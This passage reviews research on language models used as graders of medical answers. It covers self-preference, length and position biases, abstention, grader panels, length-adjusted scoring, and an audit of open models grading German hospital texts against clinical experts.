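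Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Four of six open models chose the more predictable answer more often than people did, and for those four it made little difference whether the answer was their own. On this account, models favour their own answers because they prefer familiar text, which could also make graders prefer machine-written answers to those written by doctors.

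GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.52, as the size of the bias. They could not test whether perplexity explains the bias in GPT-4 because they could not obtain its perplexity values.

That figure may be far too high. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so most of their mistaken votes would have gone against it. If 5% of the votes were mistakes, a grader that always chose the better answer would agree with nearly all the votes for GPT-4 but with only about 63% of the votes against it. This unbiased grader would appear to have a bias of 0.37 in GPT-4's favour.

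*Who Judges Matters* gives better evidence for the role of familiarity. Graders from the writer's model family assigned each word, on average, about twice the probability that graders from other families did. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, and the remainder was still statistically significant. The reduction doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because a familiar text may also match the grader's medical judgements or its criteria for a well-organised answer.

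Pombal and colleagues' results fit the familiarity explanation less well. For each of nine open models, they took the quarter of texts most predictable to that model and compared its own texts in that group with other models' texts. Self-preference should have disappeared if familiarity fully explained it. It remained on the code tests (a ratio of 1.48) but barely remained on HealthBench (1.03).

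Whether a model recognised a text as its own when asked was a better predictor. On the code tests, the ratio was 1.88 for a model's own texts that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. Yet in the Stanford study, telling graders who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so knowing the writer can't be the main cause. More likely, the features that make a text recognisable also make it appealing to the grader. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that a grader's response style and the data from the later stages of its training both affect self-preference.

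A model may also favour its own answers because it misses an error when grading for the same reason it made the error when writing. GPT-5's results on code fit this explanation, since a model that misunderstands a task when writing a program will probably misunderstand it again when checking the program. Giving the grader the correct facts could remove this kind of self-preference, but not a preference for a familiar style.

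### German exam answers and ten physicians

MedQADE, a German benchmark, has the physician ratings that the Stanford study lacks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took 3,800 questions from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Each question is a sentence with one missing term. Five models each filled in all the gaps, giving 19,000 answers.

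Ten physicians labelled the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten rated the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician added a vote when those two left any answer without a majority. Nine models, including the five that had written the answers, then graded all the answers by the same rules. Like the physicians, they could see the answer on the original flashcard.

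The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, did about as well as a typical physician on the 200 shared questions. Its kappa with the physicians' majority verdict was 0.694, while each physician's kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. OpenAI's best grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 0.616, and the weakest of the nine graders, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327.

Philipp and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how often a model marked its own answers correct with how often graders from other families did. Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than the outside graders did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception, the small Qwen3-4B, did so 4.4 points less often. In five of six comparisons between models from the same family, the grader also marked the other model's answers correct more often, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite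 marked the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash correct 6.2 points less often.

These figures do not separate self-preference from how leniently or strictly each grader scores in general. The positive results could come from graders that score every model high, and the two negative ones from graders that score every model low. Subtracting each grader's usual leniency towards unrelated models would have corrected for this.

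The comparison also uses other models as the reference, although physicians had labelled the same answers. Checking the scores against the physicians' labels could show whether a model scored its own answers too high or the other models scored them too low. Philipp and colleagues plan to release the ratings, so others could run that check.

If the self-preference is real, style can hardly explain it. The models had to give only the missing word or short term, so there was almost no style to recognise. More plausibly, the models repeat their mistakes when grading. A model that believes a wrong term is right will write it and may then accept it as a valid alternative to the flashcard's answer.

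### Graders that almost never abstain

The instructions in MedQADE allowed both physicians and models to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer with confidence. Physicians abstained more often as the questions became harder, but the models mostly did not. The table groups the questions by the physicians' average difficulty rating.

| Rater | Easiest | Second group | Third group | Hardest |
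|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 4.73% | 5.97% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.71% | 3.57% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.65% | 6.99% | 7.50% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. Only the two smallest models abstained in more than about 0.5% of cases, and Qwen3-4B abstained most often on the easiest questions. GPT-5 Nano was the only grader whose abstentions rose with difficulty roughly as the physicians' did, but they started from a very low rate.

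A low abstention rate can be reasonable. A neurologist may have good reason to abstain on a question about eye surgery, while a model may have learned enough about both fields. The physicians also disagreed considerably about which questions were hard. But Gemini 3 Flash differed from the physicians' majority on about 12% of the answers in the shared set, and none of those verdicts came with a warning. If a hospital had relied on this grader to pick out doubtful cases for a doctor to review, the doctor would have received none.

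The difference in abstention also gives the physicians a slight advantage in the comparison of kappas. The researchers left out abstentions when they calculated agreement, so the physicians' 0.709 covers only answers that each physician felt able to judge, while Gemini 3 Flash had to judge them all.

Disagreement between graders may be a more useful warning than a grader's own abstention. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference in a test with simple instructions by removing the criteria on which graders disagreed most. Sending those criteria to a physician instead would keep them in the evaluation. Philipp and colleagues call for tests of whether the cases a grader declines to grade are the ones it would get wrong.

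### Panels of graders

Wataoka and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues both recommend using several graders from different families. If each grader favours a different model, averaging their rankings should dilute the preferences, but only in proportion to the size of the panel. In the panel of eight, GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places towards its own answer moves that answer's average rank by 0.37 places (2.94 / 8). In a panel of three, it would move the rank by almost a full place.

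Counting graders' votes on their own answers improved Sol's average place by only 0.37, but that was enough to move it ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. The other seven graders gave Sol's answers an average place of 4.67, behind Sonnet's 4.47. With all eight graders voting, including on their own answers, Sol averages 4.30 and Sonnet 4.39.

These effects would cancel out if every candidate had its own vote on the panel and all the graders were equally biased, but in the Stanford study the bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places. A candidate with no relative on the panel would get no help. Ignoring each model's vote on its own answer removes only part of the bias, because its sibling still votes. By the estimates above, an average answer in this panel gained about 0.17 places from its own model's vote and 0.14 from the sibling's.

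A panel giving pass-or-fail verdicts usually decides by majority vote, so a biased member matters only when the others are closely divided. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models from different families. It reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to about 4 on the code tests but made no clear difference on the simple instructions. Some bias survives because the graders share mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of them make. Even on tests that every model's code had failed, the five graders tended to pass the same ones wrongly.

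#### Panels and agreement with clinicians

Using a panel of models may dilute self-preference and bring grades closer to clinicians' own, but the evidence for closer agreement is weak. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used three models to grade accuracy, completeness and clarity in a broad set of medical tasks. It checked the panel on 56 texts (31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions).

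The panel's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47 overall, but with so few texts, the true value could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69. The two kinds of text also gave opposite results:

| Texts | Panel | Between clinicians | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Answers to patients | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

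On clinical notes, the panel did worse than the clinicians and worse than ROUGE-L, which only measures shared wording. On answers to patients, it did better than the clinicians but slightly worse than BERTScore. Bedi and colleagues rescaled every rater's scores before the comparison, which removed differences in leniency, so the 0.47 does not measure whether the panel was too generous.

The *Nature Medicine* version of *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) adds a test of the panel's make-up. Scores from seven combinations of three graders correlated at more than 0.85 on average, and the combinations agreed on the best and worst models in 12 of 13 datasets. This is reassuring about the top and bottom of a ranking, but a small preference matters most in the middle. In *Who Judges Matters*, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the verdicts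 on pairs of answers, compared with a panel that represented all model families equally.

Neither version of MedHELM compares the panel's agreement with that of its best single member, but MedQADE does. In MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues tried all 57 possible panels of three, five or seven graders drawn from their seven strongest. The best panel's kappa was only 0.001 higher than that of Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that gain is probably overestimated, because they chose the best panel on the same 200 questions they used to measure it. In Farrow and colleagues' test with planted errors, a three-model vote detected fewer errors than its best member did.

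A panel is therefore most useful when the candidates come from the same families as the available graders. When a capable grader from an unrelated family exists, using it alone is simpler and avoids both self-preference and family preference, though it may still be too strict or too lenient. When every good grader shares a family with a candidate, researchers can exclude each grader's votes on models from its own family. Each candidate is then graded by a slightly different panel, so researchers would also have to correct for differences in strictness between the graders.

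## Long and machine-written answers scored by experts and by models

Using graders from different model families on a panel can reduce the effect of each grader's preference for its own text, but not of a preference that all the graders share. Many graders score longer answers higher, but it is hard to tell whether this is a bias because a longer medical answer may be more complete.

Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreliable Judges*, compared how six language models and 71 human experts graded free-text answers written by people and by models. The models strongly favoured the machine-written answers. The researchers call this self-preference, although it is broader than a model's preference for its own output. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found the same preference in German clinical text.

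Neither the experts nor the models could reliably identify the machine-written answers, so the models probably didn't favour those answers because they recognised the source. The models' scores rose with the length of an answer and the variety of its vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not. If models write longer answers than people do, a grader that favours long answers will appear to favour machine-written ones.

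### Long answers to the wrong question

Writers who know more may write more, and the score may reflect their knowledge, so the correlation alone doesn't show that length raises the score. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues tested whether it does by shuffling the answers so that each appeared under a question it did not answer. For example, a long explanation of insulin doses might appear under a question about back pain.

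A grader that checks whether the answer fits the question should give all of these pairs a low score. The long answers still scored high, though the short ones no longer did. Ansari and colleagues cite this as evidence that verbosity can outweigh content for some graders.

The experiment rules out one explanation, that long answers score well because they answer the question better, but it does not separate the effect of length from that of other features of long answers. A long text about insulin still has more correct facts, medical terms and structure than a short one, and it is more likely to touch on the new question by chance.

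In a second experiment, the researchers searched the models' hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads text, for a pattern that tracks verbosity. They then used steering, which means changing such a pattern directly, to see how the output changed. They conclude that verbosity is a major cause of the bias. Steering requires access to hidden states, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so this evidence comes from other models.

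The same project tested whether graders give the same scores when run again. Scores varied more between runs when requests went through a provider's online interface or were processed in batches. Most medical graders run this way, and GPT-4.1's changed verdicts on Farrow and colleagues' planted errors may be an example. Repeatable scores can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of general text, found two widely used graders that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but had severe position bias.

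### A rubric instead of a general impression

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attributes a grader's poor agreement with physicians to length bias. Its rubrics have about six criteria per case, based on the advice that verified physicians gave in the original online discussions. GPT-4.1 graded answers either by rating their general quality without a rubric or by deciding whether they met each criterion.

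Two physicians scored answers to 50 of the cases, and their average score served as the reference. The unguided scores correlated with this reference at 0.26, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The rubric-based scores correlated at 0.54. According to Yan and colleagues, the unguided grader gave too many high scores because it favoured long answers and was insensitive to safety hazards. The rubric-based grader gave zero to some answers with critical errors, such as a missed contraindication, that the unguided grader had passed.

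That explanation is plausible, but the correlations can't confirm it. Generosity alone doesn't lower a correlation, so the unguided grader must have ranked the answers differently, and length is only one possible reason.

The comparison also seems to favour the rubric-based grader, because the physicians judged the answers against the same criteria, which the unguided grader was not given. With only 50 cases, the true correlations could lie between about 0 and 0.5 for the unguided grader and between 0.3 and 0.7 for the rubric-based one.

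Even with the rubric, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians less than the physicians agreed with each other (macro F1 of 0.76 versus 0.89). The rubric scores also missed most of the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted in LiveMedBench answers.

### Specialists and lay readers

A preference for long answers could come from the people whose judgments were used to train the models. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested whether a model grader agrees more with lay readers than with specialists. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. Ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people for each field judged the same pairs.

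| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as a specialist, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as a specialist, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so GPT-4 was only modestly better than chance at predicting what specialists preferred. When told to act as a specialist, it agreed slightly more with specialists and slightly less with lay people.

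These differences rest on very few questions. All of GPT-4's percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, the instruction to act as a specialist changed the result for one question in each field, and the gap between lay people and specialists is four or five questions. Szymanski and colleagues report that gap as highly significant (p < 0.0001), but counting each of the 50 questions once would give a p-value near 0.05. Their test presumably counted every person's choice separately. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of summaries, though, GPT-4-turbo also agreed with lay readers more often than with experts.

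The written reasons for the choices link this gap to length. GPT-4 often used "clear" to mean detailed or comprehensive, while the specialists used it to mean simple language in a sensible order. One psychologist preferred a short answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find more information worrying. The specialists also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4's explanations did not mention, such as a suggested diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 gave its reasons after making each choice, so they may not describe what determined it.

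Szymanski and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because developers adjust models to produce answers that people prefer, and most of those people are not specialists. The study didn't test this. GPT-4 may also have missed the harmful advice because it lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

Specialists sometimes prefer more explanation. One dietitian in the same study chose an answer because it explained why each food was included and taught the client to choose for himself. Some link between length and score is therefore reasonable, and a useful test is whether model graders reward length more than clinicians do.

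*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The table gives the odds ratio for a higher rating when an answer is one standard deviation longer. The standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary in length. A ratio of 1 means length makes no difference, and 2 means the odds double.

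| Rater | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 |
| Clinicians | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 |

The clinicians and models rated the same answers, so the greater completeness of longer answers can't easily explain why Gemini rewarded length so much more than the clinicians did. Clinicians' ratings were less consistent, which would weaken any link with length, but GPT-5 and MedGemma were consistent and still had low ratios. Length bias evidently differs a lot between models, and a model grader can have no more of it than clinicians do.

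Rubrics create a separate problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models answer 406 clinical scenarios in a concise, default or detailed style. Scores rose by 5.8 percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters. The answers were in Chinese, where 1,000 characters contain far more text than in English, so this rate doesn't apply to English benchmarks.

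A rise like this doesn't necessarily mean the grader made a mistake. If the detailed answer names a test that the concise one left out, it deserves the point. Zhao and colleagues note that the instruction changed both the length and the content, so their figure can't separate their effects. If there is a fault, it is in the rubric, which gives credit for more content but deducts nothing for the extra reading it requires of the patient or doctor.

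### The same content at two lengths

To isolate length bias, researchers have to lengthen an answer without improving it. A grader that scores the longer version higher has length bias. For example, researchers could pad the advice "Avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin, because together they can cause serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist about paracetamol" by repeating the question, giving the warning twice and ending with good wishes.

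A grader that always chose the shorter text would pass that test, so a second one is needed. In the second test, the short version leaves out something useful, such as the suggestion of paracetamol, and the grader should prefer the longer one. For medical text, a clinician would also have to confirm that the padding in the first test adds no information and that the omission in the second removes some.

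*Judging the Judges* (2026) used both tests on general text. Three graders, including a Llama model, preferred the padded versions (+0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference). Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). When the shorter text was incomplete, all five graders chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases.

This result is encouraging for the many medical projects that use GPT-4o, but it covers only obvious filler. Padding in a real medical answer is often a list of unlikely diagnoses or a paragraph on a treatment the patient doesn't need. Such text looks like useful detail, and a grader needs medical knowledge to recognize it as padding.

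Other studies also found little length bias. *Reliability without Validity* measured a length effect below 0.011 in all its graders when they compared pairs of texts under a single rubric. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* found only weak correlations between length and graders' scores, but it calls this analysis exploratory and did not vary length separately from content. The size of the bias seems to depend on the grader, the task and the prompt, so a team has to test its own set-up.

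### Adjusting scores for length

HealthBench Professional subtracts points for long answers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here *s* is the rubric score between 0 and 1, *ℓ* is the length of the answer in characters, and *c* is 0.0000294. An answer of 4,000 characters loses 5.9 percentage points, and one shorter than 2,000 gains a little.

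Adjusting for length can change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment, but Sol led by 59.1 to 57.8 after it. The formula implies that Opus's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and Sol's about 3,100. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, adjusting by the rate they had measured themselves did not alter the ranking on real laboratory reports and changed only a few places in the ranking on the simpler scenarios.

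Length adjustment can also show how much of an apparent improvement comes from longer answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Apertus-70B on medical data, which raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points and lengthened its answers by 1,810 characters on average. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points.

However, the result depends heavily on the chosen rate. On HealthBench's hardest conversations, the same fine-tuning gained 10.0 points before adjustment and 6.0 after adjustment at the HealthBench Professional rate. The KMed report uses a rate 2.7 times as high for those conversations. At that rate, the fine-tuned model scores about half a point lower than the model without fine-tuning. Neither rate measures whether the extra 1,355 characters helped the reader.

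The formula penalizes a necessary warning as much as filler of the same length. If the rubric lists the warning, including it nearly always raises the score. With 25 points available, a one-point criterion adds four percentage points, enough to offset the penalty for 1,360 characters. A correct warning that the rubric's writers didn't think of can only lower the score, so the penalty strengthens the incentive to write for the rubric.

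A cap on length has similar drawbacks. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system of several cooperating models, reports that the system's answers under 2,000 characters scored worst on HealthBench Professional. They averaged 0.47, against 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, because they left out content that the rubrics required. The short answers may also have addressed different kinds of questions, so length may not explain the whole gap.

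The developers then set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and a limit of 4,000. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score improved. The formula adds 4.7 points for a cut of that size, even if the answers are otherwise no better.

A rubric could instead deduct points for irrelevant content, without penalizing useful detail. But this works only if the grader notices such content. In Williams and colleagues' study, every model except GPT-5 was more lenient than the clinicians when judging irrelevant content. These models showed no such pattern when judging whether important information was missing.

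## Graders replacing the expert panel at a German hospital

Most of the studies so far tested a grader in one format or looked for one bias. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, which researchers in Essen and Dortmund published in November 2026, covers pointwise, pairwise and pass-or-fail grading of German hospital texts. Clinical experts had already rated the texts, so the researchers could see which decisions would change if a language model replaced the expert panel. More than half of the ratings changed, even with a grader chosen for matching the experts well.

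The Essen researchers tested six models that a hospital can download and run itself, because European data protection law restricts sending patient data to outside companies' servers. Some hospitals already run such models. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital where 1,028 staff used an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B over five months. The Essen audit did not include GPT-4 or any other closed model. The closest relative of GPT-4 in the audit was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's downloadable model, so the results are only indirect evidence about GPT-4. Other studies have tested members of the GPT-4 family for some of the same biases.

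### The texts and the graders

| Texts | Format | Amount | Raters per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise, 7 criteria | 105 summaries | 3 or 4 clinicians |
| Summaries of nursing records | Pointwise, 10 criteria | 97 summaries | At least 4 experts |
| Discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Pairwise, 5 criteria | 35 pairs | 4 clinicians |
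| Letters explaining tumour-board decisions to patients | Pass-or-fail | 710 sections | 2 oncologists |

The pointwise criteria were adapted from PDSQI-9, the instrument from the Wisconsin study. Qwen3-235B wrote all the machine-written summaries and was also one of the graders.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote the patient letters, and seven oncologists marked errors in 50 of them (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*). A major error distorts important medical facts or seriously impairs the patient's understanding, but is unlikely to cause harm. A critical error could harm the patient, for example through a wrong instruction about therapy. The audit counted a section as faulty if either of the two oncologists who reviewed it had marked a major or critical error.

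Besides gpt-oss-120b, the graders were two versions of Qwen3-235B (one of which writes out its reasoning before answering), the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B, Mistral's Magistral Small and Google's medical model MedGemma 27B.

### Agreement in each format

The audit used Gwet's coefficients to measure agreement. Like Cohen's kappa, they correct for chance, but they don't fall as sharply when nearly all texts belong in one category.

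| Texts | Graders with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Report summaries | 0.62 to 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Nursing summaries | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Patient letters | 0.52 to 0.88 | 0.89 |

The graders did worst at choosing the better of two discharge summaries. Their agreement with the experts on which summary was more complete ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.51.

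The high pointwise figures are less impressive than they look. The version of Gwet's coefficient used here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts as 94% agreement. If experts gave every summary a 4 and a grader gave every summary a 5, the coefficient would still be 0.88, even though no ratings matched.

The average distance from the experts' median score is a more informative measure. On report summaries, every grader's average distance was significantly above the human threshold of 0.53 points. On nursing summaries, where the threshold was a looser 0.82, most graders did about as well as the experts.

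The coefficient for patient letters has a different weakness. Most sections contain no serious error, so a grader can score high without catching any. The published figures are consistent with roughly 90 faulty sections out of 710, and if so, a grader that flagged nothing would score about 0.86. The share of faulty sections that the graders caught is more informative. It ranged from 13% for one MedGemma set-up to 90% for one Qwen3-235B set-up.

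### When the experts are unanimous

An overall agreement figure can hide mistakes on the clearest cases. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Beyond correlation*, using a general test in which people and models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Claude 3 Sonnet's chance-corrected agreement with the majority answer of five people was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the people. But on the 58% of items where all five people gave the same answer, Sonnet gave a different one 11% of the time.

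People had disagreed on the hard items, which lowered the human figure and made Sonnet look better. Elangovan and colleagues also showed that even random labels can seem to agree with people as well as people agree with each other if enough of the items are disputed. They recommend reporting agreement separately for items with high and low human consensus.

The Essen researchers followed this advice. In pointwise grading, the graders' scores differed most from the experts' on items where the experts were unanimous. The researchers measured the difference with binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often the grader and the experts used each score. It is 0 if they used each score equally often and 1 if they had no scores in common.

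Part of the pattern comes from the measure itself. If the experts and the grader both give a group of summaries equal numbers of 4s and 5s, the divergence is 0. If the experts give only 4s and the grader's scores stay the same, the divergence is 0.31, because any variation in the grader's scores counts as divergence when the experts are unanimous.

On average, the graders' scores were slightly closer to the experts' median when the experts agreed more. The Essen researchers suggest that the graders drift towards average scores instead of using the whole scale as the experts do. Errors on unanimous items still deserve special attention, because they can't be explained as reasonable differences of opinion.

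In pairwise grading, by contrast, accuracy rose sharply between the most disputed comparisons and those with moderate consensus, then levelled off. The graders rarely declared a tie, so they did badly when the experts were split.

### Showing the same pair in both orders

To test for position bias, the researchers showed each grader every pair of discharge summaries twice, once with the doctor's summary first and once with the machine-written one first. If a grader prefers the first summary both times, its verdict depends on the order.

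Between 17% and 34% of verdicts reversed in this way. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was the most stable and MedGemma the least. When the human-written summary moved from first to second place, MedGemma's agreement with the experts fell from 54% to 30%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 50% to 48%.

For all six graders, the reversals also favoured the machine-written text. MedGemma switched from the human summary to the machine summary in 32% of comparisons and the other way in only 2%. The Essen researchers interpret this pattern as a preference for machine-written text.

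However, a preference for whichever text comes first would produce the same result. If a grader chose the human text when it came first and then the machine text when that came first, the researchers counted this as a reversal towards the machine. The grader in the example above makes this switch regardless of who wrote the summaries. A grader with a strong preference for machine-written text would choose it in both orders and show no reversal.

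The total votes are better evidence of such a preference, but they don't prove it either. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the machine-written one in 7.4%, with the rest tied. With worked examples in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose the human summary 66.3% of the time and the machine summary 33.7%. Because the experts so often preferred the human summary, almost any mistake raises the machine summary's share. A grader that reversed 29% of the experts' choices at random and split their ties evenly would also choose the human summary 66.3% of the time.

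The Essen researchers argue that the graders were not simply recognising their own writing, because other graders switched towards the machine text more often than Qwen3-235B, which had written it. But the switches may reflect position bias, so they can't show how much Qwen3-235B favoured its own text.

#### Which position graders prefer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described position bias in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude. It tested them on pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, and most of the graders favoured the answer shown first.

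Later results on order effects vary, even for the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, 83% of the GPT-4o-mini verdicts that showed order effects favoured the summary shown second.

The layout of the prompt may explain some of this variation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four graders compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of grader and layout, the graders favoured the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the second summary in both layouts. A team that rearranges its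 prompt therefore can't assume that the grader will still favour the same position.

Order can matter in pointwise grading too. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria within a rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. For gpt-oss-120b, the range was 21% to 38%.

#### Correcting for order

Chen and colleagues corrected for position bias in GPT-4-turbo by recording a tie whenever swapping the order of the two answers reversed its verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) provides evidence that this loses little information. The researchers tested four small open models on 534 pairs of answers, each with a reference label for the better answer. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 60% to 69% of the time, while those that reversed had originally been right only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about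 chance.

On 100 of the pairs, swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the verdicts, while repeating the comparison in the same order changed none. Repetition alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

When Zarei and colleagues made graders choose a winner, 24% to 53% of the verdicts reversed with the order. Allowing "equal" as an answer and having the graders reflect on each criterion separately reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. This measures consistency, not accuracy, since a grader that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent. Offering a tie is also not enough if the grader never chooses it. In the Essen audit, experts called 8% of comparisons equal, but gpt-oss-120b with examples named a winner every time.

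Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the second run by predicting reversals from a model's hidden states during the first. Their predictor ranked a reversing pair above a stable one 62% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital that runs its own model could use this to decide which pairs to check twice, but GPT-4 users can't because they don't have access to its hidden states.

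### Written rules, worked examples and a vote

The basic prompt in the Essen audit gave graders the criteria as the experts had seen them. The researchers also tried adding the detailed rules from the experts' training, adding examples of correct verdicts, or having three graders vote. The vote combined gpt-oss-120b, Magistral Small and the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning.

The table shows how rules and examples changed the results compared with the basic prompt. The ranges for pairwise and pass-or-fail grading are in percentage points.

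| Prompt | Pointwise error | Pairwise accuracy | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Rose for all six models, by 0.015 to 0.25 points | Rose by 9.6 for one model, fell by 2.9 to 7.0 for three | Rose by 7.5 to 10.2 for four models, fell by 9.8 for MedGemma |
| Worked examples | Fell by 0.055 to 0.08 points for three models, rose by 0.014 for one | Rose for all six models, by up to 14.2 | Changed by between −14.8 and +16.7 |

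Rules made every model's pointwise scores worse, especially those of the larger models, but often helped the models find serious errors. Examples usually helped with pointwise and pairwise grading but had mixed effects on finding errors. Qwen3-235B without reasoning missed more errors when given examples and caught more when given rules. No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats.

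The Essen researchers suggest that a model already has a useful sense of words such as "accurate" and "thorough" from its training, and that written rules replace that sense with an unfamiliar definition while examples refine it. No experiment in the audit tested this explanation. The rules also made the prompt longer and may have been harder to apply without the rest of the training that the experts received. Researchers could test the effect of length by giving a grader the same rule in a few words and at full length. If length were the problem, the short version should harm the grading less.

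Detailed instructions don't always make a medical grader worse. In a project described by Genovese and colleagues, a GPT-4o grader scored answers to medical questions from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 with the first prompt to 0.94 with examples and to 0.62 with guidelines. The developers refined the prompt in stages, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the guidelines.

Examples can also introduce errors. When Llama wrote the patient letters, Pakull and colleagues gave it an example of a well-written letter for half of the drafts. Critical errors appeared in 40% of the letters written with the example and 20% of those written without it, although the difference could be due to chance. In six letters, the model had copied details from the example, including a drug that was not indicated for the patient. A grader could similarly copy the verdict from an example that only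 superficially resembles the case it is grading.

The three-model vote did not clearly improve agreement with the experts. The Essen researchers tentatively attribute this to outlying verdicts from some of the models. In the Wisconsin study, panels of graders also did no better than the best single grader.

#### Chance and reasoning

The researchers ran every set-up three times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance element in a model's output. The Qwen models without reasoning gave the most repeatable pointwise scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. The standard deviation for gpt-oss-120b was 0.29 points, and adding examples raised it to 0.36, although the model's average error fell. But in pass-or-fail grading, gpt-oss-120b was the most repeatable grader and Qwen3-235B without reasoning was the least. A team that changes the grading format therefore needs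 to test repeatability again.

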